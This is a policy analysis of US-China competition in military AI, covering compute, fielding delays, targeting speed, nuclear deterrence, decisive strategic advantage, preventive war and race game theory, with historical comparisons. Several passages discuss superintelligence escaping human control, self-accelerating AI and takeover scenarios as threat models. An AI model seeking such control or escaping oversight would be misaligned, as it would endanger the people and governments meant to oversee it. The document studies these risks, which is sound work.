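# The US-China Competition in AI and Military Power: National Leadership, Commercial Models and Faster Weapons

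## The question and the terms it depends on

The United States and China are the two leading powers in artificial intelligence (AI), and both governments expect it to affect military power. American companies make the strongest models. Chinese companies are some months behind and publish many of their models for anyone to download. Both countries' armed forces want to use AI to read intelligence, choose targets, write code and plan operations. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration now calls the Pentagon, issued an AI strategy under the heading "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance".

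The contest in its present form is about ten years old. In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The same year the Pentagon began Project Maven, which used algorithms to sort through drone video. It grew into the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting and intelligence software. In October 2022 the US government restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model close to the best American ones, which surprised people who had assumed the chip controls would set China back by years. By the end of that year President Trump had relaxed the controls and let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, Nvidia's second most powerful AI chip.

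### Two questions

The first question is whether a country's overall position in AI matters more for military power than whose commercial models score higher. A commercial model is one that a company sells or releases, rather than keeping it for internal use or giving it only to a government. A country whose companies release better models may still have a worse-equipped army. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an unnamed US official who pays privately for Claude, the model of the American company Anthropic. The official said that 20 minutes with Claude at home does the work that takes four hours on government systems.

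That is a factor of twelve, and model quality does not seem to explain it, since the military's own platform, GenAI.mil, had just added ChatGPT and Grok, both leading American models. The official complained instead that other software could not call the model, that the model could not read the official's inbox, and that the official could not use it to build agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own. This is one person's estimate for unspecified work, and access evidently varies, since a Pentagon task force was teaching sailors in Hawaii to build agents that July. The estimate is also not evidence of whether Chinese officers are better off. But it does show how a country can have the best models in the world while its own staff work without them.

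The second question is how the strategic balance changes when a force can destroy targets faster. In December 2020 the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps held its first Scarlet Dragon exercise. An algorithm found an inflatable tank standing in the open in commercial satellite images, and the system sent the target to a Marine missile unit, which hit it. Passing the target took 743 minutes, more than twelve hours, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. Nearly four years later, the corps could pass a target in under a minute, according to MeriTalk.

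The figure covers only the handover of the target, so it is easy to misread as the gain for the whole strike. If everything else (moving the launcher, the missile's flight, checking the damage) takes three hours, for example, the total time falls from about 15 hours to about three. The whole strike is then about five times faster, even though the handover is more than 700 times faster.

The gain in speed has since appeared in a real war. According to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, US forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, and more than 13,000 in 38 days. Yet Iran was still attacking US forces in the region almost nine months later, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Steven Feldstein, a former US official whom O'Connor interviewed,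 thinks leaders have confused the pace and scale of strikes with victory.

### The layers of AI leadership

"Ahead in AI" can mean at least five different things, and a country can have some of them without the others.

The American lead is widest in compute, the chips and data centres that companies use to train and run models. Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, writes in *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) that US firms control roughly 70 per cent of the world's AI compute and Chinese firms about 10 per cent. Most of those chips serve paying customers, so a country's share is a better measure of what its government might draw on in an emergency than of what its forces have today.

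Some models are not available to the public, and public rankings miss most of them. Anthropic, for example, restricted its Mythos model because of its hacking ability. *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (Sanger, Volz and colleagues, 2026) reports that officials at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, argued that finding and patching weaknesses in the Pentagon's systems would be far harder without Mythos. The government was also testing whether the model could break into well-protected foreign networks.

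Those rankings measure commercial models. Kahl judges the difference between the best American and Chinese models to be marginal already for drafting, translation and routine code. The size of the gap on harder work depends on how it is measured. A lead in commercial models can also benefit rivals, because foreigners can rent access to them. Baptista (2026) reported in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* that Chinese military researchers have used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train defence systems. Open-weight models offer no exclusive access at all, because anyone, including a foreign army, can download their trained parameters and run them.

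State access means whether a government can use the models its own companies make, and on what terms. In February 2026 the Trump administration declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and barred it from federal contracts, after the company refused to loosen its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's models had been the first on the military's classified networks, as Toh and Mullins (2026) note in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*. In July the Air Force told contractors to remove Anthropic's products by 1 September, but within a month it told them they could ignore the order for now. The NSA kept using Anthropic's Mythos despite the ban. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in late September, ABC News reported in *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

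It is hard to say how much this harmed the armed forces. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters in September that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other suppliers and that soldiers preferred the newer ChatGPT. Michael was defending the department's own policy, so his remarks are weak evidence about quality. In October, Toh and Mullins still thought it unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement, but among the reports they link to on the difficulty of removing Claude, those with dates are from March.

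Finally, adoption means routine use by the forces. A Pentagon official said in September that more than 100,000 personnel use the Maven Smart System, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). That figure shows how many people use the system, but not how much it has improved their work.

A little arithmetic connects the layers. Let *L* be the lead, meaning the number of months that the follower needs to reach the capability the leader has now. Let *D* be the fielding delay, the number of months between a capability existing in a laboratory and armed forces using it routinely. The leader's forces then get a given capability ahead of the follower's by

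*L* + *D*(follower) − *D*(leader)

months. Take a lead of six months, a delay of 24 months for the leader and one of 15 for the follower (all invented numbers). The answer is minus three: the country with the better laboratories equips its forces three months after its rival. And the formula flatters the leader, because it assumes that the follower waits until its models are equally good. An army that makes heavy use of slightly worse models can start sooner.

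Kahl makes this point more broadly in an essay that divides the competition slightly differently, into frontier models, computing infrastructure, influence over the technology and standards the world uses, and the use of AI in physical things such as robots, factories, vehicles and weapons. An edge in one of these, Kahl writes, "does not automatically translate into an advantage in the others". The likely result is what Kahl calls asymmetric bipolarity, with American firms ahead in the most advanced services and Chinese firms ahead in spreading cheaper models abroad and putting AI into machines.

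The word "automatically" matters in that sentence because some advantages do carry over. Kahl also says that abundant compute lets American companies train larger models and serve more customers. The weak point is getting companies' models into military use. Kahl and Mitre argued earlier, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, that US security agencies lacked early access to the latest models, bought slowly and resisted change, while China's policy of civil-military fusion, which obliges civilian industry to serve the armed forces, gave it a structural advantage. The complaint about access is now partly out of date, as the NSA's use of Mythos shows. Kahl and Mitre infer China's advantage from its policy, but procurement records are a better test.

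### Three meanings of faster destruction

People who say that AI will make destruction faster may mean any of three things. Faster targeting shortens the time between finding a target and hitting it, which is minutes or hours. Faster weapons development shortens the time between an idea and a weapon in service, which is usually years. Faster disarming means destroying a rival's nuclear forces before the rival can launch them. The Department of War opens its strategy memo with two of these, predicting that "AI-enabled warfare" and "AI-enabled capability development" will redefine military affairs within a decade.

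Faster targeting, faster weapons development and the ability to disarm a large nuclear power need separate evidence, because we can infer little about one from success at another. An air force that hits a thousand buildings in a day may be unable to find a single submarine. A laboratory that designs a better missile in a month still has to wait for test ranges and factories. Wars and exercises show how fast targeting has become, but no state has ever tried to disarm a large nuclear power, so for that there are only models and arguments.

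The targeting cycle, which soldiers often call the kill chain, runs from finding a target to checking the result of the strike. American doctrine divides it into six steps: find a possible target, fix its location, track it, target it by choosing a weapon and getting approval, engage it by firing, and assess the result. AI helps most with reading data and passing it on. The head of US Air Force Special Operations Command credited AI with cutting the time needed to warn aircrews of Iranian threats from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. Software does not make missiles fly faster or replace those already fired. It can shorten approval and assessment, but only by giving people less time to catch a mistake.

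Deterrence means preventing an attack by convincing the opponent that it would go badly. A state can make the attack likely to fail (deterrence by denial) or threaten painful retaliation (deterrence by punishment). In the simplest model of deterrence by punishment, an attacker holds back when *p* × *C* is greater than *G*, where *G* is what it hopes to gain, *C* is the harm retaliation would do, and *p* is how likely it thinks retaliation is. Nuclear weapons make *C* so large that even a small *p* is enough to deter. AI could strengthen or weaken deterrence. If it helps a defender sink an invasion fleet sooner, it strengthens deterrence by denial. If it leads an attacker to believe, even wrongly, that it can destroy the other side's missiles, it lowers *p* and weakens deterrence by punishment.

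Second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack, keeps *p* high. States protect it by hiding missile submarines at sea, moving launchers around on trucks, burying missiles in hardened silos and maintaining several channels for sending the order to fire. If two rivals both have it, each can ruin the other no matter who shoots first, so neither gains much by rushing to attack.

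A counterforce strike is an attack meant to destroy the enemy's nuclear weapons before they can be used. If an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 200 warheads at separate sites, independently of the rest, two will survive on average. The chance that none survives is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13 per cent. A 99 per cent success rate, which would be excellent in an ordinary air campaign, would therefore probably leave the attacker facing retaliation. Analysts use nuclear force models to estimate whether AI could improve those odds enough to matter.

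### The dispute over "arms race"

An arms race usually means a contest in which two states each build up weapons because the other is doing so. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that scholars tend to reject the term for the AI competition as a whole. Their main reason is that AI, like electricity, is a general-purpose technology used across the economy. Warheads have one use, and a government that feels safe can stop building them, but companies would keep building data centres even if the military rivalry ended, because they have customers and commercial competitors.

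The scholars' objection is limited, because they accept that the wider competition can contain an arms race in military applications of AI. Hatz's sample also consists of people who already found the nuclear comparison worth making. Some of the scholars use "technology race" instead of "arms race". One model in the review suggests that such races are most dangerous when the competitors are closely matched, and that spending on safety can add to the risk by encouraging earlier deployment of immature systems.

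Others worry about how the phrase affects the people who use it. An essay in Foreign Affairs (2019) argued that falling behind is less dangerous for each country than the perception of a race, which pushes everyone to deploy unsafe systems. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, reject even the plain word "race". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out that AI companies have promoted the idea of a race for years and benefit from it. That is a reason for suspicion, but the idea could still be true. Officials have not taken the scholars' advice. Singh (2026), in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, found the words "In the AI arms race" on page five of the January strategy, in a passage about system architecture that did not justify using them.

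### Three positions

One camp holds that whoever first builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people, will gain a decisive strategic advantage. Such an advantage is a superiority large enough to impose one's will on all other states. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, describes this view as the thinking behind Washington's strategy and disputes it. A second camp, which includes Kahl and Mitre, holds that rivals soon get similar models, so the winner is whoever puts them to best use. A third holds that nuclear weapons limit what either country can achieve with AI, since a state that can still retaliate does not have to submit to one with better AI.

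Two compatible objections to the idea of a decisive lead are that adoption decides who gains the advantage and that nuclear weapons limit what the advantage can achieve. To overcome both, the capability gap would have to grow so wide that slow adoption no longer mattered, and it would have to give the leader a way to prevent nuclear retaliation or make the threat of it not credible.

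## Theory: how a lead in AI could become military power

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence* (2014). He meant an advantage large enough for "complete world domination", a much higher bar than the military superiority the United States had over Iran in 2026. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* traces the underlying idea to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than people would also be better at designing machines, so each generation would build a better one until people were far behind.

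*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives two conditions for AI to put its first owner in that position. The jump in military capability has to be very fast, because a gradual one gives other states time to build their own systems or to interfere. It also has to defeat nuclear deterrence. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (Delaney) points out that even then, a state could be nearly certain of beating any rival and still risk losing cities to the warheads it missed. A government facing that risk might well leave its rivals alone.

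Two estimates of how likely this is are far apart, and neither is based on data. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney gives the first country to develop superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all mental work) a more than 50 per cent chance of gaining a decisive advantage. A reader who had looked into the same question replied that the chance was below 10 per cent, because hardly any of the imagined capabilities would reliably stop nuclear retaliation.

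### Four routes from a lead to superiority

Proponents describe four routes from better AI to a superior military: a sudden new weapon, faster research across all weapons, faster industrial growth, and AI that speeds up its own development. They mostly expect these routes to reinforce one another, but each has its own weakness.

The most dramatic way a lead in AI could become military power is through a sudden new weapon. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this a "superweapon" and distinguish two degrees of advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue opponents without disabling their nuclear deterrent, for example through a cyberweapon or a new generation of drones. With a "strategic monopoly", it could also negate the deterrent, perhaps by making submarines detectable or intercepting every incoming missile. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former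 OpenAI researcher, expects a strategic monopoly. He writes that the advantage "would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents" and imagines robot factories making thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile (*Situational Awareness*, 2024, quoted in Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025).

The interceptors show the problem with this route. Building a thousand for each of a rival's 200 missiles would mean building 200,000. AI might design them quickly, but people would still have to test, build and deploy them, and the rival could see this happening and build decoys or more missiles. The political scientist James Fearon thinks such countermeasures would defeat even a superintelligence. Subnuclear weapons are more plausible, especially software-based ones, but by definition they leave the rival able to retaliate.

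AI could create a military advantage by speeding up research in general, without depending on any single invention. Hendrycks and colleagues describe superintelligence as "a way to fast-track all future military innovation", and compare a country that had it alone to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on the contest with China, makes a more modest argument. Anthropic expects AI to speed up research in semiconductors, biotechnology and advanced materials, so that a lead in AI becomes a lead in all the technologies that matter for national security.

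*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports the sceptics' reply that new ideas still have to get through procurement and production. Suppose a new missile takes ten years, of which research and design take two. If AI makes research and design ten times as fast, the missile arrives after 8.2 years. That is a useful gain, but not an overwhelming military advantage. Faster research would help much more where research is most of the work, as it is with software.

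Faster industrial growth would give a country more of everything, including weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues reason that many capable AI agents amount to a skilled workforce, so a country can turn money into labour by buying chips. Its power would then depend on how good its AI is and how many chips it has to run it. The American lead in compute should matter most here, but this is also the slowest route to military power. Katzke and Futerman compare it to the Industrial Revolution, when new technologies spread gradually through whole economies. If AI spreads like that, the leading country might not gain a decisive advantage, because others would have time to adopt it too and keep roughly level. Chinese firms' strength in putting AI into machines would help China keep up.

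The fourth route is AI that speeds up its own development. The case for a decisive advantage largely depends on it, because it is supposed to make the other three routes fast enough. The argument is roughly that AI will at some point do most of the work of AI research, so the number of skilled people will no longer limit progress. Whoever gets there first would then use each improved AI to build a better one, and extend their lead. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person, copied 10,000 times. They do not assume that this would make progress a million times faster, but they write that even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of AI development into a year. Aschenbrenner concludes that "a lead of mere months could be decisive".

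Anthropic also argues that America's advantage in chips would make the leader American. A company with more chips can run more experiments and find better algorithms, which get more out of the same chips. According to an analysis of manufacturers' plans that Anthropic cites, the Chinese firm Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027.

The best evidence against this route is that Chinese companies have kept up so far. Anthropic itself says they do this by smuggling chips, renting chips in foreign data centres, and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. US prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Outright theft is also possible. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, writes in *The Artificial General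 Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that the leading companies are far from ready to stop a determined state from stealing their models. Katzke and Futerman point out that even the Manhattan Project leaked. But a thief still needs chips to run a stolen model, so copying does more to close the gap in model quality than in how much AI each side can run.

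Anthropic believes the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 by stopping smuggling and distillation. This forecast may be right, but it isn't a neutral estimate, because the company has an obvious interest in the matter. Anthropic sells the kind of models that Chinese companies copy, and in its paper it asks the government for tighter chip controls, action against distillation and support for American AI exports, all of which would benefit the company.

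### The military window

All four routes end with armed forces using something their opponents lack. The military window is how long they alone have it. By the formula given earlier, it equals the lead plus the follower's fielding delay minus the leader's fielding delay. The numbers below are illustrative and are in months.

| Lead | Leader's fielding delay | Follower's fielding delay | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
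| 7 | 18 | 12 | 1 |
| 7 | 24 | 12 | −5 |
| 24 | 18 | 12 | 18 |

If the leader is seven months ahead in AI but takes 18 months to field new technology, while its rival takes 12, it has the new capability to itself for one month. If the leader's delay grows to 24 months, the rival fields the capability five months before it. With an 18-month delay and a lead of 24 months, the top of Anthropic's range, the leader would have a window of 18 months, which is long enough to matter in a war. But it could get most of that window without better models. If it kept its seven-month lead and cut its delay from 18 months to three, the window would be 16 months.

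Anthropic thinks the delays are already short. It writes that when a new model becomes better at autonomous targeting, finding software flaws or coordinating swarms, the government that controls it can field the new ability "in weeks, not years". If that is true for both sides, the delays nearly cancel out and the window is about as long as the lead. Fielding an ability within weeks is plausible for hacking tools, which need no factory, but for swarms the military must already have the drones. Anthropic also concedes that adoption can outweigh quality. In the worse of its two scenarios for 2028, Chinese models are slightly worse than American ones, but the balance of power still shifts towards China because its government and army make better use of AI.

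The same seven-month lead would be worth more if AI progress sped up. Suppose the leader reaches the point where its AI progresses ten times as fast, and the follower reaches it seven months later. In those seven months the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in 70 months, or nearly six years, at the old pace. If both then continue at the new pace, the follower is still seven months behind by the calendar, but the gap in capability is ten times as large as before.

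Proponents tend to leave out that fielding delays grow in importance by the same factor. Once the technology in both armies dates from the fast period, a window of one month is worth ten months of progress at the old pace, well short of 70. If the leader takes 24 months to field anything, the follower's forces are ahead by five months, or more than four years of progress at the old pace. Faster AI progress by itself therefore makes a slow bureaucracy more harmful. For the lead to become decisive, AI would also have to speed up fielding, or be so powerful that the leader could act without waiting for its army to adopt it.

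### Attacking before the lead matures

A follower that expects to be at the leader's mercy has a reason to act while it still can. The usual explanation comes from a 1995 article by Fearon, which Delaney applies to AI. War destroys things that both sides want, so two rational governments should prefer a deal that reflects their relative strength. They may fail to reach one because they disagree about who is stronger. Such disagreement is easy with AI, since satellites can photograph a data centre but not the model inside it. They may also fail because the stronger side cannot commit to honouring the deal later.

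A made-up example shows how the commitment problem works. Two states dispute something worth 100. The follower has a 40 per cent chance of winning a war today and would lose 15 by fighting, so war is worth 25 to it. In two years, when the leader's AI has matured, the follower's chance of winning will be 10 per cent and it can expect to bargain for only about 10, so fighting now looks better. The leader would willingly promise it 30 for ever, which would leave both better off than a war. But the follower knows that in two years the leader will have no reason to keep the promise.

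If nuclear weapons raise the follower's loss from war from 15 to 1,000, no ordinary loss of influence justifies attacking. The follower has to believe that waiting would be about as bad as nuclear war. The prospect of a decisive strategic advantage is one of the few that could make an attack on a nuclear power look rational, so the idea can be dangerous even if no such advantage is possible.

Hendrycks and colleagues think this fear could keep the peace. Under what they call "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", named after mutual assured destruction, a state that bids for dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, which deters it from trying. The rivals would begin with espionage and covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks, and as a last resort strike data centres or threaten other targets. Hendrycks and colleagues believe this situation already exists, because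 data centres are easy to damage and hard to protect. Putting them underground would make construction take three to five times as long. To keep the stand-off stable, they want governments to spell out how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals inspect them.

They also cite as a precedent that the US government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The example is awkward for them because the United States did not attack, even though China had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. China tested its first bomb in 1964 and now has hundreds of nuclear weapons.

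Delaney breaks the argument into three steps and gives each a probability. The first is that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence (about 70 per cent). The second is that China, given that belief, sabotages American AI and delays it by at least six months (60 per cent). The third is that the United States, given both, backs down instead of risking a world war (60 per cent). Multiplied together, these come to about 25 per cent. The exact figure means little, since three guesses of 50 per cent would give 12.5 per cent and three of 80 would give 51, but the calculation shows that the theory depends on all three uncertain steps.

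Critics have found problems with each step. It is hard to say when a rival has crossed the line, because an AI project grows by a few more chips and a slightly larger training run at a time, whereas a nuclear attack is a definite event. Delaney replies that vague threats can also deter. A government also cannot easily see how close its rival is, which is the main objection in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Karl Mueller of RAND, an American research organisation with long ties to the military, argues that a state can't credibly threaten to punish covert sabotage of its data centre if it cannot tell who did it. Zachary Burdette, also of RAND, and co-authors rate the danger of preventive war so low that *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) puts them at the opposite extreme from Hendrycks and colleagues.

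Rendall and colleagues take a middle position. Leaders are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy the rival's programme, and a government seems unlikely to risk nuclear war over something that looks harmless. Yet the United States did risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would become much more likely if a rival's AI were visibly speeding up its own development. They also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and is already the most likely place for a war between the two countries.

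If spies can steal the leader's models, its lead doesn't last, but the follower has little reason to attack. If they can't, the lead lasts and an attack becomes more tempting. Katzke and Futerman treat this as a dilemma for anyone who wants the United States to race. It is also a difficulty for Anthropic, which considers a narrow lead the dangerous one because companies in a close contest will skimp on safety testing. Both arguments could be right, since a narrow lead may lead to less safety testing and a wide one may make war more likely.

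### Whether to race

Rendall and colleagues see three risks in racing to superintelligence. One is war. Another is that the United States loses the race, since at most one country can win. The third is that nobody keeps control of the AI, because both countries have done too little of the research needed to make it do what its makers want. Rendall and colleagues consider loss of control the worst of the three because it could end in human extinction.

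Aschenbrenner answers that a country with a comfortable lead can use some of it to work on safety, then offer its rivals a settlement from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes a lot. China would have to let the United States build superintelligence without interfering. It would then have to accept American terms, or the United States would have to disarm it with tolerable losses. Washington would also have to want to use its lead for safety, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign of that under the Trump administration.

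Katzke and Futerman argue that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which racing is the best choice only if the other side races too. Many people who accept that racing is dangerous still think it unavoidable, because they believe the other side will race whatever happens. They are treating the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if neither had. Katzke and Futerman illustrate the trust dilemma with these payoffs, where the first number is for the United States and the second for China.

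| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 10 by holding back and 2 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. So each country wants to do what the other does, and both prefer mutual restraint. Let *q* be the probability that China holds back. Holding back is worth 10*q* to the United States, and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. Holding back is better whenever *q* is above one ninth, about 11 per cent. With payoffs like these, neither country has to be certain of the other, and even inspections that miss some violations would be good enough to make restraint the better choice.

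The result depends almost entirely on the value of 2 assigned to racing alone. If that value is *W*, the required probability is 1/(11 − *W*). When *W* is 8, the United States has to be at least 33 per cent confident that China will not race. When it is 9, the figure is 50 per cent. Above 10, no amount of confidence is enough, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman make *W* low because they expect a lone racer to face attack, loss of control, or a takeover at home by whoever commands the superintelligence. Someone who shares Aschenbrenner's optimism would put it well above 10. The two camps disagree about how dangerous winning would be, and analysing the game cannot resolve that disagreement.

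Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that the danger to humanity may not be enough to stop a government from racing to build superintelligence. Suppose Washington sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America doesn't. If it considers Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control, it will race. It will hold back only if it also counts the risks of provoking a war or of a takeover at home, and these add more than ten percentage points.

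Katzke and Futerman are perhaps too hopeful about checking compliance. They expect a superintelligence project to stand out because it would need enormous data centres. But American companies already build data centres of that kind to serve their customers, and a satellite photograph does not reveal which models they are training. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the same collection as Brundage, think that AI's military and civilian uses are too entangled for traditional arms control. Katzke and Futerman agree about AI in general but make an exception for superintelligence.

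It therefore matters whether China is racing, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that it is. At least in public, China does not talk or act as though it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. The American decision to sell China H200 chips doesn't look much like racing either. Rendall and colleagues worry that talk of a race will start one. In terms of the table, each country would lower its estimate of *q* because of what the other says.

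### The uncertain period before AGI

Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the RAND collection, thinks the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives, when nobody knows how far the others have got. Kreps starts from the security dilemma, in which a state that can't tell whether a rival's new capability is defensive or offensive assumes the worst and arms itself, and the rival then does the same. Progress in AI is harder to judge than a missile arsenal, which can be counted, because it is hidden in code, data and private computing clusters. Kreps compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when American and Soviet uncertainty led to one crisis after another.

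On this argument, a faster race could be safer because it would shorten the uncertain period. Kreps hopes that once AGI exists, governments could use it to simulate crises and predict how a rival would react to a blockade or a troop movement. Brundage disagrees and sees the speed itself as the danger. Companies already test their models for only days or weeks, whereas they sometimes used to hold them back for months. The three leading companies say in their policies that they may relax their safeguards if competitors do.

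Kreps's argument depends on more openness than a race is likely to produce. Kreps assumes that governments and competing companies can follow one another's progress through published test results and the amount of computing used. Rendall and colleagues expect racing to make everyone more secretive, and a foreign government has to guess at what a restricted model like Mythos can do. Kreps also assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while Rendall and colleagues note that many now expect it within ten. Under Kreps's theory, a shorter wait should be better, but only if governments and companies can see one another's progress.

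### Showing restraint

If a rival would attack because it fears being crushed, the leading state could try to show that it will not crush anyone. Patell and Guest examine how the United States might do this, and begin by explaining why it is hard. A promise is credible when the state making it would lose more by breaking it than by keeping it. But a state with a decisive advantage could gain so much by breaking its promise, and would have so little to fear from others, that ordinary consequences such as a damaged reputation would hardly deter it. Its intentions may also change, because a president who makes the promise sincerely may be succeeded by one who does not intend to keep it.

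Expensive gestures don't solve the problem, because an aggressive government would make them too. It has even more to gain from keeping its rivals calm until it is ready. Patell and Guest see more promise in penalties that depend on later behaviour. The United States could, for example, place valuable assets in escrow and forfeit them if it broke its word. Its AI companies could also write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave, so that the models would refuse to help violate it. But developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and a rival would still have to make sure there was no secret model without this rule.

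Partial reassurance may be enough to prevent a war. Suppose China thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get it, and a 40 per cent chance that the United States would then use it to destroy the Chinese state. The overall risk is 10 per cent. If American assurances reduce the last figure to 10 per cent, the overall risk falls to 2.5 per cent, which may be too low to justify a war. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why Patell and Guest consider modest measures worthwhile, though no measure would reassure a government that was certain of the worst.

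Some RAND researchers would rather lower the stakes of the race. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry resilient enough to recover quickly from an attack, so that a rival would gain little by attacking it. Submarines and hardened silos steadied the nuclear rivalry in a similar way. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint and assurances instead of threatening preventive war. Other RAND work suggests that a country that comes second in the sprint to advanced AI could still pull ahead later if it is more resilient to the accidents and disruption that follow.

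Rendall and colleagues propose a simpler step, giving safety research away. No country gains if a rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with Moscow about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because it did not want anyone firing a Soviet missile without permission. Sharing methods for controlling AI would need no inspections or treaty, and it would suggest that Washington does not want a race. However, Beijing still would not know what a future president might do with a decisive advantage.

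## History: what earlier technological leads were worth

Neither country has yet turned a lead in AI into a lasting military advantage over the other, so evidence of what such a lead is worth has to come from older technologies. Four cases come up often: the American nuclear monopoly after 1945, the British battleship *Dreadnought*, the German tank divisions that beat France in 1940, and American precision strikes against Iraq in 1991.

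| Case | Length of the lead | When a rival matched it | What the leader gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| US atomic bomb, 1945 | Four years | 1949 for the bomb itself, about 1978 for the number of warheads | Perhaps an earlier end to the war with Japan, but little control over Soviet policy |
| HMS *Dreadnought*, 1906 | Three to five years | 1909 for the first German equivalent, about 1914 for overall quality | A head start in building, which Britain then kept up by building more |
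| German armour, 1940 | None in tanks, about two and a half years in using them | November 1942, by the Soviet Union | The defeat of France in six weeks, though Germany lost the war |
| US precision strike, 1991 | Very roughly 20 to 25 years | No clear date, but China and Russia had accurate long-range weapons by about 2015 | A quick victory over Iraq with very few losses |

The nuclear monopoly is the closest any state has come to a decisive strategic advantage. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union followed in August 1949 with a design its spies had taken from Los Alamos. Declassified US figures show that the United States had only two bombs at the end of 1945, nine in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. According to the historian David Alan Rosenberg, the Americans kept none of those 50 assembled, and putting one together took 39 people more than two days.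 The stockpile jumped to 170 in 1949, the year the monopoly ended. In terms of the window formula, the United States used up most of its lead by taking so long to field its own weapons.

The American nuclear monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in June 1948. Washington sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, although none of them could carry an atomic bomb. It also supplied the city by air until Stalin lifted the blockade. Moscow also turned down the Baruch Plan, an American proposal to put dangerous nuclear work under an international body. One study in the review by Hatz concludes that the Soviets saw the plan as a way to cement American dominance. Perhaps the monopoly stopped Stalin from going further in Europe, but nobody can check that. The United States might have gained more from the monopoly by attacking before the Soviets had a bomb, as some urged,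 but Truman rejected preventive war.

Britain's *Dreadnought* had the firepower of two or three older battleships and made all of them obsolete. Britain had more of those than any other country, so the new ship erased much of its existing lead. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, calculate that Germany copied it within three to five years, even though Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the German navy, had obstructed turbine research and German yards had kept drawing obsolete designs until late 1905. At Jutland in 1916, the only major battle between the two fleets, 2.45 per cent of British shells and 2.3 per cent of German shells hit their targets.

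By the Battle of Jutland in 1916, Britain's naval advantage over Germany was in numbers. Britain brought 37 modern battleships and battlecruisers, and Germany brought 21. Britain lost more ships and more men, but the German fleet rarely challenged it in the North Sea again. British shipyards mattered for longer than the design of any one ship. This is perhaps the best historical argument for judging a country by its overall position in AI, especially its compute, rather than by its best model.

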